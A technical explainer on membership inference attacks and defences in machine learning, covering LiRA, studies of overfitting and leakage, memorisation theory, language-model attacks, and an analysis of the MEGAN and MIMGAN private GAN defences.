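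One census record leaked only through the model's predictions on other records. When the attacker queried the model on the record itself, the attack never identified it. When the attacker instead queried 15 artificial records whose predictions were influenced by the census record, the attack identified that record in 14% of the models trained on it, with no false positives. A developer who checked only the record's own score, however accurately, could miss this leak.

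### The likelihood-ratio attack

The attack that Rahmani and colleagues used on their image classifiers gives each record its own test in a more systematic way. Carlini and colleagues call it LiRA, short for likelihood-ratio attack. To test one record, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without.
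2. Note the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to φ = log(p/(1 − p)). This spreads out values close to 0 and 1, so that the results roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. Find φ for the target model, and divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second.
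5. Call the record a member if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the attacker sets according to how many false accusations are acceptable.

The attacker can use the same 256 models to test every record, provided each record is in the training data of a random half of them. To save compute, the attacker can instead train only models without the record and check whether the target model is unusually confident on it by comparison.

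An invented example shows why a separate test for each record matters. For an ordinary photograph, reference models average φ = 6.3 if they trained on it and 6.0 if they didn't (both above 99.7% confidence). For an unusual photograph, they average 4 (98%) with training and 0 (50%) without. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the target model gives φ = 4 for both photographs. This value is about 3,000 times as likely for a member as for a non-member if the photograph is the unusual one, but about half as likely if it is the ordinary one. An attacker who used a single cut-off for all records would treat the two photographs alike, and would rank a typical ordinary non-member, with φ near 6, above the exposed member, with φ = 4.

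Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with a single loss cut-off on CIFAR-10 classifiers with about 92% test accuracy. The attacks' average accuracies were fairly close, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the single cut-off. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the single cut-off found none of the members, while LiRA found 8.4%, or about 2,100 of 25,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found about 550, with less than one expected mistake. At the 0.1% rate, using a separate cut-off for each record gave a true-positive rate of 1.7%. The rescaling and the fitted distributions raised it to 5.6%, and querying mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

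LiRA's average success against three classifiers rose with the train-test gap, but its ability to identify training records confidently did not always follow it. All three classifiers had 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100. At low false-positive rates, the CIFAR-10 model was easier to attack than the ImageNet model, although its gap was less than a third as large.

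To find out what makes a record easy to identify, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 odd images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and measured how far apart the two fitted distributions were for each image. The distance was close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, larger for images of the same kinds of object from another dataset, and much larger for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Because a model has to memorise a random label, its confidence in that label is good evidence that it trained on the image.

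### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests overstated the danger because the target models were too confident about their training data. They trained 256 models for each set-up. Some set-ups used stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied image augmentation, dropout and heavier weight penalties. Others added transfer learning to these measures, starting from a network already trained on a large public dataset. The table gives LiRA's results when the attacker can use the true membership labels to choose the best threshold. The loss ratio is average test loss divided by average training loss.

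| Data and training | Accuracy gap (points) | Loss ratio | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 6.3 | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 4.7 | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, also transfer learning | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 27.5 | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 11.5 | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, also transfer learning | 9.2 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
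| Shopping records, original | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Shopping records, less overfitting | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| Traffic signs, original | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, less overfitting and transfer learning | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the combined measures cut the true-positive rate to a twentieth of its previous value while raising test accuracy from 93.6% to 97.0%. On traffic signs, LiRA did little better than chance. These results weaken the case that every well-generalised model leaves a substantial group of people exposed.

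Jebreel and Sánchez recommend the loss ratio as a warning sign because it reflects confidence as well as accuracy, and they found that it rose with LiRA's success across 41 set-ups. It explains why the original CIFAR-10 model leaks more than the best CIFAR-100 model despite a smaller accuracy gap. But the ratio, like the gap, compares two averages, and it isn't a precise guide. The original CIFAR-10 model has a loss ratio seven times that of the original CIFAR-100 model and leaks less, and the shopping classifier leaks more than the CIFAR-10 model with a slightly higher ratio.

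An outside attacker also has to set the threshold without knowing which records the target model was trained on. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore took thresholds from the reference models, aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and assumed that one candidate in 100 was a member. LiRA's precision on CIFAR-10 then averaged 95% for the original models, 67% with less overfitting, and 49% with both less overfitting and transfer learning. At 49% precision, a positive result is poor proof of membership, but it is still much more informative than the initial 1% probability.

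The list of exposed records also changed from one round of training to the next. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings and different random seeds. The attack flagged 4,833 of the 50,000 images in at least one round, but only 367 in all 12. The ranking of images by exposure was steadier. On average, two rounds shared 330 of their 500 most exposed images. Exposure therefore depends partly on the record and partly on chance. This makes it hard to draw up a definitive list of vulnerable people, but it doesn't protect anyone the released model exposes, as Jebreel and Sánchez acknowledge.

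### When a defence raises leakage but not the gap

In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) compared common defences on two classifiers, one for shopping records and one for CIFAR-10. They come from the same research group as Jebreel and Sánchez but used simpler attacks, based on loss and prediction uncertainty. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

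| Training method | Shopping: gap | Shopping: advantage | CIFAR-10: gap | CIFAR-10: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.2 | 13.9 | 12.1 | 22.1 |
| Early stopping | 7.3 | 10.4 | 12.0 | 22.0 |
| Weak weight penalty | 5.6 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| Medium weight penalty | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10.3 | 20.5 |
| Strong weight penalty | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Weak penalty, 25% dropout | 2.9 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
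| Weak penalty, 50% dropout | 2.1 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Label smoothing | 10.6 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Differential privacy | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Most of the defences lowered the gap and the advantage together. Differential privacy gave the strongest protection but cut test accuracy from 88% to about 60% on both datasets. A weak weight penalty with 25% dropout was a better compromise. It left accuracy almost unchanged on the shopping records and raised it on CIFAR-10.

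Label smoothing, by contrast, increased leakage. It discourages overconfidence by training a network to give less certain answers. With ten classes, for example, the target might be 91% for the correct label and 1% for each of the others, instead of 100% and 0%. On the shopping records, the gap rose only from 10.2 to 10.6 points, while the advantage rose from 13.9% to 16.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gap rose by 1.5 points and the advantage by 15 points.

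Khalil and colleagues suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the predictions for training records. A network that fits its training data well will give members almost exactly the 91% it was trained to output, while its outputs for unseen records will vary more. The two sets of outputs can therefore become easier to distinguish even if the share of right answers stays the same. The tables don't report variation between training runs, so the small change on the shopping records could be partly noise, but the change on CIFAR-10 is hard to dismiss as noise.

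Khalil and colleagues then examined the most exposed images in the CIFAR-10 model with 25% dropout, and found that these were often outliers within their class. One was a cat behind a red net, and another a tiny bird in a large sky. A method that highlights the pixels behind a prediction showed that the model relied on details such as the net. This evidence is weakened by the model's overfitting, since it had 99.9% training accuracy and an 8-point gap. They also identified the exposed images by their loss in a single model, an approach that Carlini and colleagues found no better than chance at low false-positive rates. However, experiments with reference models by Long and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues also suggest that unusual records are more exposed.

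Khalil and colleagues propose protecting such records after training by blending the model's output for a record with the typical output for its predicted class. The further a record is from the centre of its class, the more its output changes. On the same CIFAR-10 model, blending cut the advantage from 15.4% to 7.7% without changing training or test accuracy. They tested it only against their two simple attacks, and an attacker who compared each record with reference models might do better.

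### Does accuracy on rare cases require memorisation?

If outliers are the most exposed, a developer might try to stop the model from memorising them, but Feldman argues that this can make the model less accurate. Suppose a classifier that has to recognise birds is trained on thousands of photographs of sparrows but only one of a rarer species. If nothing else in the data shows that this species is a bird, the model can label the photograph correctly only by memorising it. Memorising it also helps the model label new photographs of the species, which is worthwhile if the species makes up about 1/n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set. If the photograph is an oddity that will never recur, memorising it doesn't help with new pictures. But a single example doesn't show which case applies, so to do well on rare species the model has to memorise the oddities too.

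Feldman's main theorem puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong)

A one-off example is the only one from its group, and τ is the average frequency of a group given that exactly one example of it turned up. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs. A model that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten classes. The extra errors fall mainly on the rare groups, so protecting unusual people by not fitting their examples can also make the model less accurate for them.

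The argument depends on the data. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it assumes that rare groups make up a fairly large part of the data (5–10%, for example), few labels are wrong, and the algorithm can't distinguish useful rare examples from noise. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, likewise presents the theory as one for data with many rare and atypical cases. If few groups have a frequency near 1/n, τ is negligible, and so is the error added by not memorising.

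A model may also learn about rare cases from an earlier dataset. This could be why transfer learning made Jebreel and Sánchez's CIFAR-10 classifiers more accurate while they also leaked less. A network already trained on many kinds of bird can learn a rare one in the new training set with less memorisation. The developer then has to consider whether the model exposes anyone in the earlier dataset.

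Feldman's argument explains why some records are memorised, but not why the gap might be small. Since average memorisation equals the expected accuracy gap, a model that has to memorise many labels will have a large gap. The theorem is also about classifiers that must label rare cases correctly, so it doesn't show that a GAN's discriminator has to memorise its training records for the generator to produce good images.

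### Language models that see each text once

Developers often train large language models for a single epoch, so the model sees each text only once and has less opportunity to memorise it. Simple attacks on these models have often done little better than guessing. Some studies reported much greater success, but took their non-members from texts written after the model's training cutoff. Their attacks could therefore succeed by distinguishing newer texts from older ones.

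In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a stronger attack would work. They trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text and ran LiRA with 128 at a time. The target models had between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The attack worked only modestly on average against models trained for one epoch on an amount of text suited to their size. Its AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, where 0.5 is guessing.

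Larger models weren't consistently more exposed. The AUC was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Repetition had a clearer effect. For a 44-million-parameter model, training twice on half of the texts instead of once on all of them raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, although the total amount of training was the same.

The risk also varied among texts used to train the same model. Texts that the model saw later in training tended to be easier to identify as members, and length also affected the risk. Two people whose texts are in the same training set can therefore face different risks simply because of the order of the data. Surprisingly, the texts that were easiest to identify were not especially likely to be ones an attacker could extract word for word, so a developer who checks only for copied text could miss people whose membership is exposed.

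### Estimating exposure record by record

LiRA is too expensive for many developers to run as a routine check, since it needs hundreds of extra models. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, by Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, proposes an estimate that needs only the finished model. It starts from the result for linear regression that a record's expected gap depends on how badly the true relationship predicts its value (ε) and how unusual its inputs are (h). The gap is approximately

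2ε²h / (n − p)

where n is the number of training records and p is the number of input features. The two properties multiply. A record with three times the usual error and four times the usual h has an expected gap 36 times as large as a typical record's, and a few such records would hardly change the average.

The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues apply a similar calculation there. They score each record using the model's error on it and how unusual the record's input to that layer is. To test the score, they trained 200 reference models per task, used LiRA to find the most exposed 1% of records, and checked how many of these were among the 5% that their score ranked highest. Picking 5% of all records at random would catch, on average, 5% of the most exposed ones.

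| Task | Ranking by training loss | Ranking by the new score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Blood-cell images, pretrained network | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% |
| Film-review sentiment, last layer of BERT only | 10.7% | 8.2% |

The score takes between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as long to compute as LiRA's reference models take to train, and it beat training loss on seven of the eight tasks in the full study. It is useful for deciding which records to examine first. But it missed nearly two thirds of the most exposed records on CIFAR-100, so a low score doesn't show that a record is safe.

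Dorseuil and colleagues warn that deleting the highest-scoring records and retraining often exposes other records. Earlier work calls this the "privacy onion effect". A record is unusual only compared with the rest of the data, so removing the most unusual records can leave the next most unusual with fewer neighbours.

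## Can attack accuracy fall while the gap stays the same?

Yes, but the best attacker's advantage can't fall below the gap. If the scores of members and non-members both spread out while their averages stay the same, the two groups overlap more and become harder to tell apart. On handwritten digits, a GAN built by Shateri and colleagues cut the LOGAN attack's accuracy from 32% to 11%, where guessing gives 10%, while the gap went from 0.03 to 0.04. On their three other datasets, both the accuracy and the gap fell.

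### Measuring the overlap

Shateri and colleagues propose measuring a discriminator's overfitting with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, ρ, instead of the gap. If p(s) is the share of members with score s, and q(s) the share of non-members, then

ρ = Σ √(p(s) · q(s))

with an integral in place of the sum when scores are continuous. Each score adds a lot to ρ only if it is common in both groups. Identical distributions give 1, and distributions with no score in common give 0. For the earlier example of a discriminator that gives only three different scores, ρ = √(0.5 × 0.2) + √(0.3 × 0.3) + √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.93.

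The coefficient limits what an attacker can learn from the score. Let π be the share of records that are members, and P the lowest error rate that any attacker can reach from the score alone. Shateri and colleagues use a result from 1967:

½ − ½√(1 − 4π(1 − π)ρ²) ≤ P ≤ √(π(1 − π)) · ρ

When members and non-members are equally common, P is half of 1 minus the total variation distance, as Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, shows. Putting the two results together gives

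1 − ρ ≤ best advantage ≤ √(1 − ρ²)

For the discriminator with three scores, the best advantage must be between 0.07 and 0.36, and its actual value is 0.30. This version holds for any mix of members and non-members, because neither the advantage nor ρ depends on the mix.

The total variation distance equals the best advantage exactly, but Nielsen points out that the exact error rate is often intractable, whereas ρ has a simple formula for many common distributions. That makes ρ useful for theory, but it adds little for a developer who already has a list of scores.

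A high ρ can also hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose 2% of members get a score that no non-member ever gets, and everyone else's scores follow the same distribution. Then ρ is √0.98, or 0.99, although the attacker can name those 2% without a single mistake. More generally, if the attacker wrongly accuses a share f of non-members, the true-positive rate can be as high as

sin²(arccos ρ + arcsin √f)

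With f = 0.1%, this ceiling is 29% for ρ = 0.86 and 3% for ρ = 0.99. So raising ρ protects people from confident identification, but at ρ = 0.99 the true-positive rate can still be 30 times the false-positive rate.

Shateri and colleagues first compared ρ with the gap on three ordinary GANs. They had the same generator and were trained on the same 10% of MNIST, but had different discriminators.

| Discriminator | Gap | ρ | LOGAN accuracy | Total variation distance |
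|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.55 | 0.50 | 60.4% | 0.75 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.66 | 54.4% | 0.59 |
| Mild | 0.03 | 0.86 | 31.9% | 0.35 |

Going from the very strong discriminator to the strong one removed almost three quarters of the gap but lowered the attack's accuracy by only six percentage points. The mild discriminator had almost no gap, yet the attack was still three times as accurate as guessing. However, the three GANs rank in the same order on every measure, so this is weak evidence that ρ is the better predictor.

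### How spread changes the overlap

When both groups' scores follow normal distributions, ρ depends on the averages (μ₁ for members, μ₀ for non-members) and on the standard deviations (σ₁ and σ₀). The formula that Shateri and colleagues give can be rearranged as

ρ = √(2σ₀σ₁ / (σ₀² + σ₁²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₀)² / (4(σ₀² + σ₁²)))

The square root measures how similar the two spreads are, and equals 1 when they are the same. The exponential compares the gap with the spread. If both groups have spread σ, this simplifies to

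ρ = exp(−gap² / 8σ²)

and the best advantage is 2Φ(gap/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z.

Suppose members score 0.55 on average and non-members 0.45, a gap of 0.10. The attacker's best rule is to call every record that scores above 0.50 a member.

| Spread of each group | ρ | Members above 0.50 | Non-members above 0.50 | Best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
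| 0.05 | 0.61 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 69% | 31% | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.97 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

The gap is the same in every row, but the attacker's advantage falls by more than two thirds from the top row to the bottom row.

Spreading out only one group's scores doesn't work nearly as well. If the spread of members' scores widens to 0.20 while that of non-members stays at 0.05, ρ rises only from 0.61 to 0.65. The attacker now calls a record a non-member if its score is between about 0.35 and 0.53. This range contains 93% of non-members and 30% of members, so the attacker's best advantage is 0.62, only slightly below the original 0.68.

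Widening the spread of one group's losses helps if that group had the narrower spread to begin with. In classifiers, this is often the training group, because a network that has fitted its training data gives nearly all of it a tiny loss, while losses on new data vary widely. *RelaxLoss* (2022) describes a defence that sometimes takes training steps that increase the loss. These steps raise large losses more than small ones, which spreads out the training losses. *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss* (2024) proposes a modified loss function that also makes training losses more varied. But RelaxLoss narrows the generalisation gap as well, so its success doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the wider spread.

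Attack accuracy depends on the spread of the scores relative to the gap. Stretching or squeezing all the scores doesn't lower attack accuracy, because the gap changes in proportion to the spread and the records stay in the same order.

Scores between 0 and 1 can spread only so far. They are most spread out when every record scores exactly 0 or 1, and the best advantage then equals the gap, which is 0.10 here. (The normal formula would give 0.08 for a spread of 0.50, but a normal distribution that wide puts many scores below 0 or above 1.) The bounded range also limits the coefficient ρ, which can't exceed √(1 − g²) when the raw-score gap is g. A ρ of 0.99 is therefore impossible when the gap is larger than about 0.14.

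### MEGAN: an uncertain discriminator

Shateri and colleagues propose two defences. The simpler one, the maximum entropy GAN or MEGAN, changes only what the generator tries to achieve. An ordinary generator learns to make the discriminator confident that synthetic records are real, which pushes D(G(z)) towards 1. MEGAN's generator learns to make the discriminator as unsure as possible. It maximises the average of

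H(D(G(z))), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. Measured in bits, it is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.9 and 0.08 at p = 0.99, so the generator does best when the discriminator scores generated images at 0.5. The discriminator trains as in an ordinary GAN. In each round, the discriminator gets one update and the generator usually gets several.

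If the discriminator is always the best possible, MEGAN has the same solution as an ordinary GAN, in which the generator's distribution matches the training distribution. This is reassuring about image quality, but it doesn't show that MEGAN protects privacy. If we take the training distribution to be the finite training set itself, a generator that only copied training records could match it perfectly.

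The argument for privacy uses Fano's inequality, a theorem that limits how accurate a guess can be when the evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty. Shateri and colleagues reason that an overfitted discriminator makes few errors in separating real records from generated ones, so a defence should keep its error rate from getting too low. Shateri and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2024. In the 2023 preprint, the inequality reads

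error rate ≥ (average entropy − 1) / log 2

This can never give a positive number. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1 bit, so the top of the fraction is zero at best. The problem comes from using a weakened version of the theorem that suits tasks with many possible answers. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the standard form for M equally likely answers:

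error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log M

where I is the information that the guess carries about the truth. With M = 2, the right-hand side is −I / log 2, which is zero or less.

A stronger form does work for two answers. It uses the binary entropy function H, as in the version that *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) states, and for a yes-or-no answer it reduces to

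H(error rate) ≥ average entropy

If the average entropy is 0.5 bits, the discriminator must be wrong at least 11% of the time, and at 0.9 bits, at least 32%. More entropy does force more errors, so the reasoning behind MEGAN still holds despite the slip.

A larger problem is that these are the discriminator's errors in telling real records from generated ones, not the attacker's errors in telling members from non-members. Suppose a discriminator gives every training record 0.51, every unseen record 0.49 and every generated record 0.50. The average entropy of its outputs is almost exactly 1 bit, the maximum. Yet an attacker who calls every record above 0.50 a member is never wrong. MEGAN could in principle produce such a discriminator, so the case for MEGAN has to rest on experiments.

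### MIMGAN: penalising leaked information

The other defence, the mutual information minimisation GAN or MIMGAN, adds a third network. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Shateri and colleagues want a synthetic image to carry as little information as possible about the training data, and train MIMGAN as follows:

1. Draw some training records and generate some synthetic ones. Update the discriminator in the usual way.
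2. Pair each synthetic record with a training record at random. The third network, called the adversary, sees the synthetic record and predicts its partner, giving a mean and a covariance for the pixels. Update the adversary to make the true partner more probable under its prediction.
3. Update the generator to fool the discriminator and to make the adversary's predictions worse. A number λ sets the weight on the adversary.

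Shateri and colleagues call this approach heuristic, and the mathematics behind it is indeed loose. They start from the information that a synthetic record carries about the *whole* training set, and show that

I(training set; synthetic record) ≤ (n − 1) · H(one record) + I(one random training record; synthetic record)

MIMGAN is designed to shrink only the last term. Even if that term were zero, the bound for 7,000 training digits would still allow the synthetic image to reveal as much information as 6,999 complete digits contain.

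Because the pairing is random, once the training set and generator are fixed, a synthetic digit carries no information about which training digit it was paired with. The adversary's best strategy is then to ignore the synthetic digit and make the same prediction every time, in which case the generator can't affect the penalty. In practice the adversary is never perfectly trained, so the penalty still has some effect on the generator, but it may act more like a disturbance to the generator's training than a measure of leaked information.

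PIGAN, by Hassanzadeh and Tillman, avoids this difficulty. Its generator receives the partition code that the third network tries to recover, so that network has a real connection to detect.

MIMGAN's objective does not include the spread of the discriminator's scores either. Shateri and colleagues observed in their histograms after training that MIMGAN makes the scores of members and non-members more spread out, whereas MEGAN concentrates them around 0.5.

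### Results on digits and clothing

The main experiments used GANs trained on a random 10% of either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The attack was again LOGAN, from Hayes and colleagues. The advantage column is calculated from the attack's accuracy with the usual formula.

| Data and model | Gap | ρ | LOGAN accuracy | LOGAN advantage | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary GAN | 0.03 | 0.86 | 31.91% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
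| MNIST, MEGAN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 11.68% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 10 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 21.94% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 20 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 16.73% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 100 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 11.30% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary GAN | 0.13 | 0.83 | 33.41% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MEGAN | 0.00 | about 1.00 | 11.01% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 10 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 21.71% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
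| Fashion-MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 20 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 15.96% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MIMGAN, λ = 100 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 11.47% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The MNIST results for MIMGAN are the best evidence for the claim. MNIST has 70,000 digits, and the attack picks out 7,000 of them as likely members. About 2,230 of these are members when the target is the ordinary GAN, and about 790 are when it is MIMGAN with λ = 100. Guessing would find 700. The gap did not shrink, and the two models have the same generator and discriminator designs, so a simpler network can't explain the drop in attack accuracy.

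The figures also fit the explanation based on spread. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gap of 0.03 and a total variation distance of 0.35 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.03. MIMGAN's gap of 0.04 and distance of 0.09 would imply about 0.18. Real scores aren't normally distributed, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that MIMGAN's scores are several times as spread out.

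The drop in the LOGAN attack's accuracy exaggerates the protection. From the ordinary GAN to MIMGAN with λ = 100, the attack's advantage fell by 94%, but the best possible advantage, given by the total variation distance, fell by only about 75%. The attack achieved about 70% of the best possible advantage against the GAN and about 16% against MIMGAN. PrivGAN's results had the same pattern. The coin-tossing attack, whose advantage equals the gap, would reach 0.04 against MIMGAN with λ = 100, almost three times LOGAN's 0.014.

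That last comparison holds only if the gap is in raw scores. Shateri and colleagues' definition allows either raw or log scores, and they don't state which they used. Raw scores are more likely, because they describe the gap as a difference in the discriminator's output, and because none of the paper's 20 models has a gap larger than the total variation distance, which is the upper limit for a raw-score gap. A log-score gap can exceed that limit, and would probably be much larger than 0.55 for the very strong discriminator, which gives many unseen digits scores close to 0.

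On Fashion-MNIST, the three versions of MIMGAN show that attack accuracy can fall while the gap stays nearly the same. As λ rose from 10 to 100, the best advantage fell from 0.24 to 0.08, while the gap went from 0.02 to 0.03. Comparing MIMGAN with the ordinary GAN doesn't support the claim, because the gap also fell, from 0.13 to 0.03. It had to fall, since a best advantage of 0.08 is impossible with a gap of 0.13.

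MEGAN doesn't test the claim, since it closes the gap on both datasets. Part of its success on MNIST may also come from its smaller discriminator, which has about 28,000 parameters compared with about 107,000 in the ordinary GAN's. The comparison of ordinary GANs showed that a different discriminator can halve the attack's accuracy.

### When the gap is large

Shateri and colleagues also tested both defences on chest X-rays and anime faces. They trained the GANs on 20% of each dataset, so random guessing is 20% accurate.

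| Data and model | Gap | ρ | LOGAN accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ordinary GAN | 0.39 | 0.74 | 36.4% | 0.49 |
| X-rays, MEGAN | 0.03 | 0.98 | 21.2% | 0.06 |
| X-rays, MIMGAN, λ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 24.5% | 0.09 |
| X-rays, MIMGAN, λ = 20 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 21.8% | 0.08 |
| Anime faces, ordinary GAN | 0.48 | 0.70 | 48.5% | 0.58 |
| Anime faces, MEGAN | 0.06 | 0.99 | 22.3% | 0.08 |
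| Anime faces, MIMGAN, λ = 20 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 33.8% | 0.27 |
| Anime faces, MIMGAN, λ = 100 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 21.8% | 0.07 |

Here MIMGAN closed most of the gap, and on anime faces the gap kept falling as λ rose. For both ordinary GANs, the total variation distance was only 0.10 above the gap, so a defence that did not change the gap could have removed at most 0.10 of the best attacker's advantage, or about a fifth of it. On MNIST, by contrast, the ordinary GAN's gap was 0.03 and the distance was 0.35, so nearly all the leakage was above the minimum set by the gap.

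A developer can therefore spread out the scores instead of closing the gap only when the gap is already small compared with the leakage. If a discriminator has badly overfitted, any defence that defeats the best attack on its scores must also shrink the gap, even if it wasn't designed to.

The X-ray results also show that a developer who runs only the LOGAN attack can think a model much safer than it is. The attack's accuracy of 36.4% against the ordinary GAN converts to an advantage of 0.20. If the gap of 0.39 is in raw scores, the coin-tossing attack would have an advantage of 0.39, nearly twice as large.

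The paper gives no measure of how much results vary between training runs in any of its experiments. A change in the gap from 0.03 to 0.04 could easily be chance, but this doesn't matter much because the claim requires only that the gap didn't fall substantially. The attack's success declines steadily as λ rises on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which is unlikely to be chance.

### What the defences cost

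To measure image quality, Shateri and colleagues trained a classifier on each GAN's synthetic images and tested it on a fixed set of images. (They label the result "GAN-test", but elsewhere in the paper they use "GAN-train" for this procedure, and "GAN-test" for training on real images and testing on synthetic ones.)

| Model | MNIST: LOGAN accuracy | MNIST: classifier accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: LOGAN accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: classifier accuracy |
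|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.2% | 96.9% | 44.5% | 81.0% |
| MEGAN | 12.1% | 94.2% | 12.2% | 77.2% |
| MIMGAN, λ = 100 | 13.0% | 93.0% | 11.4% | 77.7% |
| PrivGAN, two partitions, λ = 10 | 12.2% | 77.5% | 13.0% | 67.1% |
| GAN with differential privacy | 10.1% | 59.7% | 10.4% | 56.2% |

MIMGAN lowers the classifier's accuracy by about four percentage points on MNIST and three on Fashion-MNIST. These drops are small compared with those of the other private GANs, although on MNIST the classifier's error rate more than doubles, from 3.1% to 7.0%. MEGAN does slightly better than MIMGAN on MNIST and slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST. It also needs no extra network, whereas MIMGAN's adversary roughly doubles the number of parameters to train. MIMGAN's advantage is that a developer can choose a smaller λ and accept some leakage in return for better images.

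The ordinary GANs in this comparison leak much more than those in the main experiments. On MNIST, the LOGAN attack was 59.2% accurate against them, compared with 31.9% in the main experiments. Network size doesn't seem to be the reason, because the 4.69 million parameters that Shateri and colleagues report match the generator and mild discriminator from the main experiments. Longer training might explain it, but the paper doesn't give a reason. It also doesn't report the gap or ρ for these models, so we can't tell whether MIMGAN left the gap unchanged in the runs where we know how much quality it lost.

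MEGAN and the ordinary GAN have the same number of parameters here, which makes this a fairer test of MEGAN. The attack's accuracy still fell from 59.2% to 12.1%, so a smaller discriminator is probably not the main reason MEGAN works.

The comparison puts the rival defences at a disadvantage. Shateri and colleagues ran privGAN with λ = 10, the setting that protects most but also damages images most. In privGAN's original tests on MNIST, λ = 1 had already cut attack accuracy to 12.0%, with almost no loss in the usefulness of the images. For the differentially private GAN, Shateri and colleagues report δ, a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, but not ε, which sets how strong the guarantee is. A weaker guarantee might have given much better images with little more leakage to this attack.

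Both defences also moved synthetic images further from the training data. Shateri and colleagues measured this by dividing the average distance from an unseen real image to its nearest training image by the same distance for a synthetic image. A ratio above 1 suggests copying. On MNIST, the ratio was 0.96 for the ordinary GAN, 0.93 for MEGAN and 0.81 for MIMGAN with λ = 100, so MIMGAN's digits were about 1.2 times as far from the training set as unseen real digits. They take this as a sign that MIMGAN would best resist attacks on the generator, but they didn't run any. The ratio is also ambiguous, because a blurred or distorted digit is far from every training image too.

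All the attacks in these experiments use only the discriminator's score, without considering which record received it. The total variation distance of 0.09 on MNIST limits how well such attackers can do. An attacker with reference models could also work out what score a particular digit would normally get, and Shateri and colleagues didn't test MIMGAN against this kind of attacker.

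## Do wider score distributions stop an attacker with reference models?

Wider score distributions stop an attacker with reference models only if the extra spread comes from randomness in training. Scores can also spread out because a discriminator always rates some records higher than others, and the attacker can use reference models to correct for that. MIMGAN kept its train-test gap on MNIST while the LOGAN attack's accuracy fell almost to guessing, but its published tests don't show which kind of spread it adds.

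### Differences between records and between training runs

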